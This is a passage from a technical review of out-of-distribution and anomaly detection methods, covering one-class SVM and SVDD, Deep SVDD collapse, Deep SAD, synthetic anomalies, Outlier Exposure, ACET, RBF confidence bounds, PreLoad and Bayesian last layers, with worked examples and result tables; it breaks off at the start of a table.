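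A high score was expected because the test inputs differed from the training data in exactly the way the gate checks. The experiment also showed that the gate barely reduced performance on familiar data. The gate cannot detect a new class whose features stay within the usual ranges, as Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez point out. For that case they use a separate score, which reached an AUROC of 77.7% when they withheld one class from training. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar inputs, it rejected 36.5% of the new class. The gate also bounds only the features tested on the way to a leaf. An extreme value in any other feature passes through, so the region that activates a leaf is a box that may be open in many directions.

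### Narrower bumps and larger models

Bump width remains a compromise in more recent designs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Continual Learning* (Udayangani, Salim and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers that learn new classes in successive batches without keeping the old data. Their output layer is a kind of Kolmogorov–Arnold network, which learns the shape of its activation functions. The layer passes each feature coordinate through a row of evenly spaced Gaussian bumps and computes a weighted sum of the results for each class. Each bump responds to only one coordinate, so it selects a slab perpendicular to that coordinate's axis.

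Udayangani and colleagues found that narrower bumps made it easier to separate known classes from nearby unknown inputs, but that narrowing every bump could reduce accuracy because the classifier became sensitive to ordinary variation within a class. They also found that the classifier more often mistook older classes for unknown ones. They therefore use narrower bumps for inputs that resemble older classes and wider ones for recent classes. The full system also uses a second score based on the geometry of the features, so its performance does not measure the effect of width alone.

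In all the work on large image models described here, bounded units appear only in the last part of the network. Lau and colleagues put one bump on top of frozen DINOv2 features, Udayangani and colleagues also keep a pretrained model frozen, and Barbu and Mou replace a single layer of ResNet-18. The networks with bumps in every hidden layer had one to three such layers and at most a few hundred units. These experiments don't show whether gradients would stay large enough to train a deep network made of bumps, where each layer multiplies them by another factor of B′.

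## Fitting a closed boundary around one class

The networks in the previous section mostly learned a boundary by contrasting normal data with known anomalies. When few or no anomalies are available, a detector can instead model the normal class alone and reject inputs that fall outside it. Of the two classical one-class detectors, one uses a hyperplane and the other uses a ball. Whether the hyperplane gives a closed region depends on the kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are.

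### Two classical objectives

Schölkopf, Platt and colleagues (2001), in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, extended the support vector machine to data without labels. In an earlier report with the same title, Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues (1999) described the goal as a simple region that a new normal input misses with at most a chosen probability. Their one-class SVM maps each of the n training examples xᵢ to a feature vector φ(xᵢ), and finds a hyperplane that separates these vectors from the origin with as large a margin as possible. It minimises

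½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/νn) Σ ξᵢ, subject to w·φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

The slack ξᵢ is the amount by which example i falls short of the hyperplane. The detector accepts x if w·φ(x) ≥ ρ.

Support vector data description (SVDD), which Tax and Duin published in 2004, puts a ball with centre c and radius R around the feature vectors instead. It minimises

R² + (1/νn) Σ ξᵢ, subject to ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

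In both methods, at most a fraction ν of the training examples lie outside the boundary, and at least a fraction ν lie on or outside it. With 200 examples and ν = 0.05, at most ten lie outside the boundary and at least ten lie on or outside it.

### How the kernel closes the region

With a linear kernel, φ(x) is x, so SVDD accepts a ball in input space, but the one-class SVM accepts a halfspace. The points (2, 3), (4, 3), (3, 2) and (3, 4) lie around the centre of class B in the running example. A one-class SVM fitted to these four normal points without slack accepts every input with x₁ + x₂ ≥ 5, including (1003, 3).

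The direction of this halfspace depends on where the origin is. *OneFlow* (2020) points out that the origin acts as the only negative example. Subtracting the mean from the data, a common preprocessing step, puts the origin in the middle of the normal class. The best w is then zero, and for any ν below 1 the detector accepts every input.

A Gaussian kernel measures similarity by k(x, y) = exp(−γ‖x − y‖²), which equals φ(x)·φ(y) for a map φ that nobody needs to compute. The optimal w is a weighted average of the mapped training examples, so the one-class SVM accepts x if

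Σ αᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) ≥ ρ,

where the weights αᵢ are nonnegative and add up to 1. The threshold ρ is positive, while the sum falls to zero as x moves away in any direction. The accepted region is therefore closed.

The two methods coincide when every feature vector has the same length. Under a Gaussian kernel that length is 1, because k(x, x) = 1, so

‖φ(x) − c‖² = 1 + ‖c‖² − 2c·φ(x).

A small distance from c is then equivalent to a large value of c·φ(x), so a ball and a halfspace can select the same inputs. The two optimisation problems also have the same solution. The same is true of a linear kernel if every input has length 1. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, add that with a Gaussian kernel both methods converge to a density level set as the sample grows.

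### An example with a bad training point

Suppose the training data includes a fifth point, (9, 3), by mistake. The table shows what SVDD accepts with and without this point, and whether it accepts two new inputs, (4, 4) and (7, 3).

| Training points and method | Accepted region | (4, 4) | (7, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four points, linear kernel, no slack | Disc around (3, 3), radius 1 | Rejected | Rejected |
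| Five points, linear kernel, no slack | Disc around (5.5, 3), radius 3.5 | Accepted | Accepted |
| Five points, linear kernel, ν = 0.5 | Disc around (5, 3), radius 2.24 | Accepted | Accepted |
| Five points, Gaussian kernel, γ = 1, ν = 0.5 | Patch around the four points, plus the single point (9, 3) | Rejected | Rejected |

In the first row, (4, 4) is 1.41 from the centre, so it falls outside the radius of 1. In the third row, slack lets the detector reject the bad point (9, 3), but that point still shifts the disc towards it, because the centre is a weighted average of the points on or outside the boundary. Each point outside has the maximum weight, 1/νn = 0.4. The disc has moved so far that it also excludes the normal point (2, 3).

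The Gaussian kernel largely avoids this by enclosing the bad point in a separate region. The detector would reject (9, 3) only if ν were above about 0.82. As γ approaches zero, the accepted region approaches the disc produced by a linear kernel. As γ grows, the region breaks up into small islands around the training points and excludes most new normal inputs.

Kernel methods scale poorly to large datasets because the computation they need grows at least with the square of the number of examples. They also depend on a similarity measure chosen in advance, and pixel-by-pixel distance is a poor choice for images.

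### Learning the features with Deep SVDD

The 2018 method of Ruff and colleagues, Deep SVDD, replaces the fixed map φ with a neural network φ(x; W), where W stands for its weights. The version with a soft boundary minimises

R² + (1/νn) Σ max(0, ‖φ(xᵢ; W) − c‖² − R²) + (λ/2) Σ ‖Wˡ‖²,

where the last sum is weight decay over the layers l. A simpler version, for data that are almost all normal, has no radius and pulls every example towards the centre:

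(1/n) Σ ‖φ(xᵢ; W) − c‖² + (λ/2) Σ ‖Wˡ‖².

Training starts with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and then reconstructs it. The compressing half supplies the starting weights for φ. The mean of φ's initial outputs on the training data becomes c, which then stays fixed. In the soft version, Ruff and colleagues recalculated R after every five passes through the data. An input's anomaly score is the squared distance between φ's output and c.

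Far from the data, this score behaves very differently from softmax confidence. *Post-Anomaly Detection Inference for Deep SVDD* (2026) uses the fact that a piecewise-affine network, such as a ReLU network, gives a score that is piecewise quadratic along any line. By the argument in the second section, an input moving away along a ray eventually stays in one affine piece, where the features change at a constant rate. Unless that rate is zero, the distance from c grows without limit and the detector rejects the input. But the rate can be zero in some directions, so the accepted region can still be open, as with the balls in feature space in the third section.

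In their main test, Ruff and colleagues treated each class of MNIST and CIFAR-10 in turn as normal and the other nine as anomalies. Averaging their AUROC scores over the ten MNIST classes gives 94.8% for the simpler version of Deep SVDD and 91.3% for a one-class SVM with a Gaussian kernel. On CIFAR-10 both average 64.8%, so learned features gave no average gain on the harder dataset. With birds as the normal class, Deep SVDD scored 50.8%, which is close to guessing. The SVM had a small advantage in these comparisons because the researchers chose its kernel width using a tenth of the test images.

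### Collapse onto the centre

Deep SVDD's loss has a trivial solution. If the network can output c for every input, the distances are all zero and so is the best radius. In feature space the region has shrunk to a point, but in input space it covers everything. Ruff and colleagues call this hypersphere collapse and identify three ways for it to happen:

- If training can move the centre, the network can set all its weights to zero and let c follow its constant output. A fixed c must also differ from that output, which is zero for a ReLU network without bias terms.
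- A bias term, the constant b that a unit adds to its weighted sum, survives when the unit's weights are zero. Later layers can then turn this constant into c.
- A bounded activation can imitate a bias. If some feature is positive for every training input, a tanh unit with a very large weight on it outputs almost exactly 1 each time.

They therefore advise fixing c away from the all-zero output, removing all bias terms, and using activations such as the ReLU that are unbounded or bounded only by zero. *Restricted Generative Projection for One-Class Classification and Anomaly Detection* (2023) misreports the advice on activations, stating that they should be bounded.

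The result on bounded activations assumes a monotonic function, so it does not formally cover bumps. A bump network can still learn a constant output, however, and does not need large weights to do so. When its weights and bias are zero, a bump centred at zero outputs exactly 1 for every input, and the next layer can use this as a bias. Weight decay pushes the weights towards zero. Removing the bias terms therefore does not protect a bump network trained only on normal data. The bump networks in the previous section trained against labelled anomalies, which a constant output cannot separate from normal examples.

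The precautions do not fully protect a ReLU network either. If a feature has the same nonzero value in every normal example, the network can multiply it by suitable weights and output c each time. An anomaly that shares this value then gets a score of zero. Salehi and colleagues write that Deep SVDD maps every input to a single point when trained for many epochs. *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (2026) still lists collapse among the method's weaknesses.

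Removing biases may also lead a network to learn worse features, according to *OneFlow*, because biases shift a unit's activation. *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) keeps the biases and allows any activation function. It instead adds a penalty to the loss, which one version implements by injecting noise and training with a cross-entropy loss.

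Even when the ball has not collapsed, it can fit the data poorly. *Restricted Generative Projection* shows an example in which much of the ball is empty, because the loss pulls normal data towards the centre without making them fill the space around it. An anomaly that falls in the empty part is classified as normal.

### Using a few labelled anomalies

In practice, an expert may have checked a small part of the data. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, extended the simpler Deep SVDD loss to use such labels. Their method, Deep SAD, takes n unlabelled examples xᵢ and m labelled ones x̃ⱼ, with ỹⱼ = +1 for normal and −1 for anomalous, and minimises

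(1/(n + m)) Σ ‖φ(xᵢ; W) − c‖² + (η/(n + m)) Σ (‖φ(x̃ⱼ; W) − c‖²)^ỹⱼ + weight decay.

The exponent turns the squared distance into its inverse for anomalies. An anomaly at distance 0.1 from the centre adds 100 to the second sum, one at distance 1 adds 1, and one at distance 10 adds only 0.01. The loss pushes hardest on anomalies close to the centre and has little effect on distant ones. Unlike an ordinary classifier, which tends to require anomalies to resemble one another, this loss has no such requirement. Ruff and colleagues also tried subtracting the squared distance instead, but that loss has no lower limit and training diverged.

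With even a single labelled anomaly, complete collapse onto c would produce a very high loss. The inverse distance would be infinite at the centre, or a million with the small constant added to the denominator for numerical stability. The network could still produce a constant output at some distance from c, but it can achieve a lower loss by separating the two groups.

The experiments used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. In the main comparison, all the labelled anomalies came from one class, and the test also included anomalies from eight other classes. With few labels, an ordinary supervised classifier was vulnerable to the unfamiliar classes, while Deep SAD could use the labels and still detect new anomalies. Its advantage was largest on CIFAR-10. Every method got worse when unlabelled anomalies were mixed into the normal data. On small tables of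 non-image data, kernel methods did slightly better, although Ruff and colleagues had tuned them on part of the test set.

They conclude that builders should always use any labels they have. Later results on network traffic and medical records, given below, support using labelled anomalies in general, but give much less support to Deep SAD itself.

### Training against random points

An ordinary classifier can also learn a one-class boundary if it has examples to contrast with the normal data. In 2005, Steinwart, Hush and Scovel set out a framework that treats anomaly detection as classification. In its usual form, a classifier learns to tell normal examples from synthetic anomalies drawn uniformly from a box around the data.

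The best possible classifier then recovers a density level set. Let h₁ be the density of the normal data relative to the uniform density, and let s be the share of normal examples in the training set. An input is more likely normal than synthetic if s·h₁(x) > 1 − s, that is, if h₁(x) > (1 − s)/s.

Suppose class B follows the circular Gaussian from the first section, with centre (3, 3) and standard deviation 0.5, and the box is a square with sides of 6. With equal numbers of normal and synthetic points, the best classifier accepts a disc of radius 1.25, which holds 95.6% of the normal data. With ten times as many synthetic points, the radius falls to 0.64 and the disc holds only 56% of the normal data. Giving the synthetic points less weight in the loss can correct for this.

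The classifier learns nothing about inputs outside the box, because no training points lie there. The method therefore guarantees closure only for the ideal region, which stays inside the box. A ReLU network trained this way might still accept (1003, 3).

### Combining known and synthetic anomalies

Lau, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, extend the idea to training sets that also contain some real anomalies. Their detector accepts x if h₁(x)/h₂(x) ≥ ρ, where h₂ is the density of the anomaly class. Setting h₂ = 1 everywhere gives the level set again. They identify two problems with the obvious alternative, which is to set h₂ to the density of the known anomalies, h₋.

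First, the ratio can be high where both densities are low. Suppose the known anomalies are patients with high blood pressure. At a very low blood pressure, the normal density h₁ might be 0.01 and the anomaly density h₋ 0.0001. The ratio is then 100, so the detector treats the patient as normal, although hardly any normal patient has such a reading.

Second, the function that the network has to learn can be discontinuous. If normal data and known anomalies occupy adjacent regions, the target jumps from +1 to −1 at the border. Every ReLU network is continuous, so it must miss such a target by at least 1 somewhere.

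Their solution is to mix in uniform synthetic anomalies, so that

h₂ = s̃h₋ + (1 − s̃),

where s̃ is the weight of the known anomalies. With s̃ = 0.5, h₂ at the low blood pressure is about 0.5, and the ratio falls from 100 to 0.02. The constant term also makes the target continuous whenever h₁ and h₋ are.

For suitably sized ReLU networks, they prove that the excess risk, the error rate above the lowest one possible, shrinks at the rate

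((log n_min)⁴ / n_min)^(α(q+1)/(d+α(q+2))).

Here n_min is the smallest of the three sample sizes (normal, known anomalous and synthetic), d is the number of features, α measures the smoothness of the target, and q is larger when fewer inputs lie near the boundary. No method can achieve a better worst-case rate, up to the logarithmic factor.

The rate is slow when there are many features. With α = q = 1 and ignoring the logarithm, halving the bound takes about 6 times as much data with two features, 91 times with ten, and 3 × 10¹⁵ times with a hundred. The known anomalies are usually the smallest sample, and generating more synthetic points than there are known anomalies does not improve the bound. The theorem also assumes that training finds the best network of the given size. It measures error on known and uniform anomalies, which may differ from the anomalies that appear in use.

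### Results on five benchmarks

Lau and colleagues tested five methods with and without synthetic anomalies, adding as many synthetic points as there were real ones. The methods were an ordinary classifier, a bump network, Deep SAD, DROCC (a classifier that generates its own synthetic anomalies adversarially) and ABC (a classifier with an autoencoder structure). The datasets were NSL-KDD, the thyroid records, records of heart arrhythmia, MVTec photographs converted to 1,024 DINOv2 features, and AdvBench, a collection of harmful texts converted to 384 features.

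Each table cell gives the AUPR without synthetic anomalies, then with them. The last two rows give the number of categories that improved across all five datasets.

| Anomaly | Random | Ordinary classifier | Bump network | DROCC | ABC | Deep SAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoS attack | 0.431 | 0.345, 0.793 | 0.716, 0.794 | 0.930, 0.856 | 0.935, 0.940 | 0.899, 0.842 |
| Probe | 0.197 | 0.180, 0.649 | 0.423, 0.690 | 0.577, 0.634 | 0.900, 0.860 | 0.871, 0.823 |
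| Remote access | 0.218 | 0.543, 0.609 | 0.565, 0.583 | 0.663, 0.582 | 0.546, 0.507 | 0.391, 0.520 |
| Privilege escalation (known) | 0.007 | 0.609, 0.486 | 0.606, 0.618 | 0.201, 0.168 | 0.226, 0.054 | 0.058, 0.018 |
| Thyroid, hyperfunction | 0.023 | 0.565, 0.817 | 0.501, 0.588 | 0.064, 0.115 | 0.092, 0.154 | 0.221, 0.161 |
| Thyroid, subnormal (known) | 0.053 | 0.512, 0.751 | 0.823, 0.826 | 0.051, 0.045 | 0.034, 0.039 | 0.053, 0.049 |
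| Arrhythmia | 0.751 | 0.854, 0.846 | 0.826, 0.853 | 0.815, 0.842 | 0.896, 0.890 | 0.863, 0.873 |
| Unknown categories improved, of 24 | | 19 | 16 | 19 | 18 | 9 |
| Known categories improved, of 7 | | 5 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 2 |

Synthetic anomalies helped the ordinary classifier most. Without them, it ranked DoS attacks and probes worse than chance, presumably because these did not resemble the one kind of attack it was trained on. The synthetic anomalies also made training more reliable. On hyperfunction, they reduced the standard deviation between runs from 0.465 to 0.039.

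In one passage, Lau and colleagues name remote access as the known attack, but their tables name privilege escalation.

Deep SAD did well on DoS attacks and probes, which Lau and colleagues consider easy, but was no better than chance on the known thyroid condition. Synthetic anomalies did not help it overall, and Lau and colleagues suggest that methods built on autoencoders need more carefully designed negative examples. Labels may not be necessary for DoS attacks and probes, since the isolation forest in the earlier bump study scored higher than every method in this table after training only on normal traffic.

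On NSL-KDD, one synthetic point per thousand real ones was enough to raise the ordinary classifier's score from 0.345 to 0.744 on DoS attacks and from 0.180 to 0.651 on probes. These points more likely help by stopping the network from treating everything unlike the known attack as normal than by tracing a level set, which so few points can hardly do in more than a hundred dimensions. With twenty synthetic points per real one, the score on the known attack fell to 0.298. Networks with eight or more hidden layers had vanishing gradients and scored exactly as well as guessing.

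### Why uniform points become less useful

Uniform sampling works well in two dimensions because many of the points land near the normal data, but in many dimensions almost none do. If the normal class fills a ball of radius 1 and the sampling box is the smallest cube around it, the ball's share of the cube's volume shrinks quickly as the number of dimensions grows.

| Dimensions | Ball's share of the cube | Expected number of 10,000 uniform points in the ball |
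|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.5% | 7,854 |
| 10 | 0.25% | 25 |
| 100 | 2 × 10^(−68)% | practically 0 |

Most points in the rest of the cube are far from the ball, so they do little to determine where the boundary lies. A classifier can separate them from the normal data perfectly and still accept a region much larger than the normal class.

On MVTec, the training data cannot guarantee a closed region. With about 300 real images per object, as in the bump study, and an equal number of synthetic points, there are about 600 points in 1,024 dimensions. In that space, a hyperplane can split up to 1,025 points in general position into any two groups, so a single hyperplane can separate the normal images from all the anomalies, known and synthetic. Synthetic anomalies still improved more scores on MVTec than on any other dataset. Lau and colleagues suggest that the known anomalies there were so sparse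 that the synthetic ones strengthened the signal for the anomaly class.

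## Making confidence fall outside the training data

The synthetic anomalies in the previous section helped a detector find where one normal class ends. Adding outliers to the training data and penalizing confidence on them extends this idea to a classifier with several classes. This lowers confidence near the outliers, but in a ReLU network confidence still tends to 1 along almost every ray. Guaranteeing limited confidence far from the data requires changing the network itself.

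### Three losses for training on outliers

Outlier Exposure, CEDA (confidence enhancing data augmentation) and ACET (adversarial confidence enhancing training) each add a penalty to the usual classification loss. They minimise

average of −ln p_y(x) over training examples + λ × average of L(z) over outliers z,

where p_k is the probability of class k, y is the correct class, and λ sets the weight of the outliers. With K classes, the penalties are:

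- Outlier Exposure: L(z) = −(1/K) Σ ln p_k(z), the cross-entropy between the prediction and equal probabilities;
- CEDA: L(z) = ln max p_k(z), the logarithm of the confidence;
- ACET: the highest CEDA penalty on any input that differs from z by at most ε in each coordinate.

The first two losses are lowest when the classifier gives every class a probability of 1/K at z. ACET's loss is lowest when this holds throughout a box around z.

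Outlier Exposure and CEDA have the same optimum, but their penalties have different gradients. With two classes, a logit gap g and a confidence p, the Outlier Exposure penalty rises with g at a rate of p − 0.5, and the CEDA penalty at a rate of 1 − p. At a gap of 10, these rates are about 0.5 and 0.00005, so CEDA has almost no effect on outliers that already get very high confidence. At a gap of 0.1, they are about 0.025 and 0.475, so CEDA has a much stronger effect than Outlier Exposure on outliers whose confidence is already close to the optimum of 0.5.

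The methods also differ in where the outliers come from. Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed Outlier Exposure, used a large collection of real data that does not overlap with the test data. Salehi and colleagues point out that somebody has to scrape, curate or download this collection. Hein and colleagues, who proposed CEDA and ACET at about the same time, used noise, which does not have to be collected. They used the same smoothed noise as in their confidence tests, half of it made from shuffled training images and half from random pixels.

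### Results on CIFAR-10

The table gives the AUROC that Hein and colleagues reported in 2019 for three networks trained on CIFAR-10.

| Test inputs | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.827 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Noise adjusted to raise confidence | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0.999 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.850 | 0.978 | 0.981 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.856 | 0.850 | 0.852 |
| Classrooms | 0.872 | 0.864 | 0.858 |
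| Other photographs (ImageNet) | 0.858 | 0.853 | 0.859 |

A classifier trained with CEDA separated noise from photographs perfectly, but small adjustments to the same noise raised its average confidence from 0.10 to 0.985. ACET training included such adjustments, and the resulting classifier resisted them even though the test used 200 steps to find each one and training used only 40. Neither method helped with photographs of unfamiliar objects. The penalty lowered confidence on inputs resembling the noise, including, for unclear reasons, house numbers, but changed it little elsewhere.

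Training on real outliers has roughly the opposite effect. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, trained networks with outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small web images. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data, the AUROC was 87.3% for an ordinary network, 95.3% for Outlier Exposure and 86.9% for ACET. This comparison favours Outlier Exposure somewhat, because CIFAR-100's images come from the same collection as the outliers. Meinke and Hein then searched near random noise images for inputs that produced high confidence. For Outlier Exposure, every search on all five datasets found an input on which the network was more confident than on the median familiar image, while for ACET at most 3.5% of searches did.

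Real outliers help most when they resemble the inputs the system must reject. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) found that random natural images were not very informative for detecting manufacturing defects in MVTec, and that Outlier Exposure also struggles when the normal data are highly diverse. A photograph of a beach, for example, does little to help a model distinguish a scratched capsule from an intact one. Outlier Exposure is still a standard baseline, for example in *Margin-bounded Confidence Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024).

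A more recent alternative creates extra training examples by blending familiar ones. In *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a network outputs a length R and a direction vector d, and training pushes d towards length 1. The uncertainty score is R × |‖d‖ − 1|. An image blended equally from two classes has a target halfway between their directions, such as (0.5, 0.5). This target has length 0.71, so its score is 0.29 if R = 1. On CIFAR-10, training on blends raised the average AUROC from about 85% to 89.4%, but a simple nearest-neighbour detector reached 91.0%. Adding blends to other detectors did not reliably help. Blends also lie between the classes, so they provide no examples of inputs beyond those classes.

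### Scaling the inputs of an ACET network

Hein and colleagues repeated their scaling test on networks trained with ACET, again aiming for 99.9% confidence and projecting the scaled inputs back to valid pixel values.

| Training data | Median factor, ordinary | Median factor, ACET | Still above 95% after projection, ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 3 × 10¹⁵ | 0.0% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 49.8 | 50.2% |
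| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 45.3 | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 0.0% |

A factor of 3 × 10¹⁵ can be ignored in practice, but a factor of 10 or 50 can't, at least for data without a natural limit. The last column is more encouraging for images. After projection, the ordinary networks were still overconfident on nearly all of their scaled images. ACET removed almost all of these cases on three of the four datasets, but it was still overconfident on half of the SVHN images. It also doesn't guarantee low confidence on other images in the box.

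Far from the training data, Outlier Exposure helps even less. On the scaled noise that Rashid and colleagues used, a CIFAR-10 network trained with Outlier Exposure accepted every image, as an ordinary network did.

### Why outliers near the boundary need not close the region

A finite set of outliers cannot cover an unbounded space. One shortcut is to surround the familiar data with outliers and hope that confidence stays low beyond them. In 2018, Lee and colleagues proposed training the classifier together with a generator, a second network that produces such outliers. In *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019), Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues examined whether this works.

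An example with one input coordinate shows the difficulty. Suppose examples of class B lie at x = 3 and outliers at x = 5. The network should be confident at the first point and give equal probabilities at the second. It can do this if the logit for B minus the logit for A is 10 − 2x, which equals 4 at x = 3 and 0 at x = 5. But this gap keeps falling beyond x = 5. At x = 10 it is −10, and the network assigns the input to class A with a confidence of 0.99995. To prevent this, the network would have to flatten the line exactly at x = 5, because even a remaining slope of 0.1 would produce a gap of 10 another 100 units away.

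Vernekar and colleagues use the ReLU theorem to make the general argument. As an input moves outward through an unbounded polytope, confidence approaches 1 unless two or more logits tie for the steepest increase. Training on boundary outliers does not enforce such a tie in every unbounded polytope.

They recommend giving the outliers a reject class of their own. In the example, 10 − 2x then becomes the gap between B and the reject class, so at x = 10 the network rejects the input with a probability of 0.99995. The line still continues beyond the outliers, but it now makes the network more confident in rejecting inputs farther out.

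Their experiment used two circular Gaussian clusters centred on (−10, 0) and (10, 0), each with a standard deviation of 1, and a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 500 units. When the training outliers were close to the clusters, the network trained to give them equal class probabilities was highly confident on many points elsewhere in a square of side 100. The network with a reject class rejected the unfamiliar points throughout the square. When the training outliers filled the whole square, both methods worked. Sigmoid units gave similar but less extreme results.

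The advantage of a reject class therefore rests on experiments in low dimensions, and Vernekar and colleagues say they cannot guarantee it. A reject class also needs outliers on every side of the data. Their generator, trained without prior knowledge of the boundary, failed to surround even the two clusters in the plane. Lee and colleagues had tried a reject class with generated images and found that it did worse, perhaps because the images left similar gaps around the data.

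### The limit built into an RBF network

An RBF network needs no outliers, because its logits fade with distance. Hein and colleagues consider logits of the form

f_k(x) = Σ α_kl exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²),

where the centres x_l are the training examples and γ sets how quickly each unit fades. Let r be the distance from x to the nearest training example, and let α be the largest value of Σ|α_kl − α_ml| for any two classes k and m. If

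r² ≥ (1/γ) ln(α / ln(1 + Kε)),

then every class probability is within ε of 1/K.

The proof first bounds every exponential by exp(−γr²), so no two logits differ by more than α exp(−γr²). The condition on r makes this bound at most ln(1 + Kε), so every probability lies between (1/K)/(1 + Kε) and (1/K)(1 + Kε).

With 10 classes, ε = 0.01, γ = 1 and α = 100, ln(1 + Kε) is ln 1.1, or 0.0953. Dividing α by this gives 1,049, whose logarithm is 6.96, so r must be at least √6.96, or 2.64. Beyond that distance, confidence cannot exceed 0.11. The coefficient bound α has little effect on this distance: increasing it from 100 to a million increases the distance only to 4.02. Because the theorem holds in every direction, any confidence threshold above 0.1 gives a closed acceptance region.

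The formula adds no constant to the logits. If the output layer does add constants, called biases, the exponentials still fade, but the probabilities approach the softmax of the biases. With a bias of 5 for one of ten classes and 0 for the others, confidence far from the data approaches 0.94 in every direction. The guarantee therefore requires removing the output biases.

Choosing γ is a harder problem. With 100 standardised features, where typical examples are about 14 apart, a network with γ = 1 assigns almost equal class probabilities even to familiar inputs. Setting γ = 1/200 gives a centre 14 units away an activation of about 0.37, but the guarantee then starts only at a distance of 37. Barbu and Mou's directly trained RBF layer also showed how much such units can reduce accuracy. Hein and colleagues described proving a similar result for a class of neural networks as a very important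 open problem.

### PreLoad's extra class

A reject class usually wins far from the data in Vernekar and colleagues' experiments, and PreLoad makes it win by construction. In this method, from Rashid and colleagues, the ordinary logits are weighted sums of the features G(x) plus a constant. The extra class has the logit

z_extra = w·G(x)² + b,

where the square applies to each feature separately and every weight in w is positive. If the features grow in proportion to distance, the ordinary logits grow at most in proportion too, while the extra one grows with the square.

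Suppose there is a single feature G, the best ordinary logit is 5G, and the extra logit is 0.1G² − 10. For a familiar input with G = 2, the logits are 10 and −9.6, so the network accepts it. The extra logit becomes larger at G ≈ 52, and at G = 60 the logits are 300 and 350, so the network rejects the input. If w, the coefficient of G², were 0.001 instead of 0.1, the extra logit would become larger only at about G = 5,000. The formula ensures that the extra logit eventually exceeds the others, but training on outliers has to make this happen at a small enough G to reject unfamiliar inputs.

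Rashid and colleagues prove that, for any feature layer, no ordinary class's probability can tend to 1 along a ray. They also prove that, for ReLU features, the extra class has the highest probability far out along almost every ray, provided that no two rows of the matrix V, which describes the features in each polytope, are identical. This condition fails whenever two ReLU feature units are off together, because both rows are then zero. The proof still works if at least one feature keeps changing along the ray, which is a weaker condition. If every feature unit is off in some unbounded polytope, the features stop changing there and the extra class may never have the highest probability.

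Winning along almost every ray is also a weaker condition than closing the region. For example, a slab is open even though almost every ray eventually leaves it. PreLoad can likewise keep accepting inputs along a strip where the features do not change.

The table gives FPR95 with familiar inputs as positive, so each figure is the percentage of OOD inputs that the network accepted. The "none" class is an ordinary reject class. DDU fits a mixture of Gaussians to the features of an ordinary network. Rashid and colleagues trained Outlier Exposure, the "none" class and PreLoad with 300,000 outlier images. The benchmark columns average the results on six sets of ordinary test images and noise.

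| Method | CIFAR-10, scaled noise | CIFAR-10, random direction | CIFAR-10 benchmarks | CIFAR-100 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 100.0 | 99.7 | 51.1 | 77.2 |
| Outlier Exposure | 100.0 | 100.0 | 11.7 | 60.2 |
| "None" class | 20.0 | 40.0 | 5.7 | 27.5 |
| DDU | 0.0 | 0.0 | 38.0 | 66.0 |
| PreLoad | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.0 | 25.9 |

The averages for the "none" class come from all-or-nothing runs. Over five runs, 20.0 ± 20.0 is the mean and standard error when one run accepts everything and the other four accept nothing. The 40.0 ± 24.5 fits two of the five runs accepting everything. An ordinary reject class can therefore look perfect in one training run and leave the region open in the next, with similar scores on ordinary images. The squared features remove this variation between runs but barely change the benchmark results, which are mostly due to the outlier images.

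### A Bayesian last layer

Bayesian methods average predictions over many plausible sets of weights. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, show that treating only the last layer this way is enough to keep confidence away from 1. Let φ be the features of an input and give the last layer's weights a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ. For two classes, the averaged confidence is approximately the logistic function of |z|, with

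z = μ·φ / √(1 + (π/8) φᵀΣφ).

As the features grow, the numerator and the square root grow at the same rate, so z approaches a finite value. Kristiadi and colleagues bound the limiting confidence by the logistic function of

‖μ‖ / √((π/8) λ_min),

where λ_min is the smallest variance that Σ gives in any direction.

A finite limit can still be high. With one feature, a mean weight of 2 and a variance of 1, confidence is 0.84 at φ = 1 and approaches 0.96 as φ grows. In an ordinary network, confidence would rise from 0.88 towards 1. To guarantee a confidence below 0.6, the smallest standard deviation has to be about four times the length of μ. If ‖μ‖ = 5 and λ_min = 0.01, the bound is only about 10^(−35) below 1.

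In a network without added constants, multiplying an input by a factor multiplies its features by the same factor, so under the formula confidence cannot fall as the input moves away from the origin. The theorem therefore only limits how high confidence can rise. Confidence falls only if the features turn towards directions where the training data left the weights uncertain.

Kristiadi and colleagues usually obtain the Gaussian with a Laplace approximation, which uses the trained weights as the mean and the inverse curvature of the training objective as the covariance. The method can therefore be applied to a network that is already trained. They choose the variance of the prior, the distribution assumed before seeing any data, to favor high confidence on familiar validation images and low confidence on uniform noise.

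The proof covers only two classes. The evidence for more classes is experimental, and the table gives the AUROC on uniform noise that has been scaled up by a factor of 2,000. The third method applies the approximation to every layer. The fourth replaces the last layer with a Gaussian process, which corresponds to a Bayesian linear layer with infinitely many features.

| Training data | Ordinary | Bayesian last layer | Bayesian, all layers | Gaussian process |
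|---|---|---|---|---|
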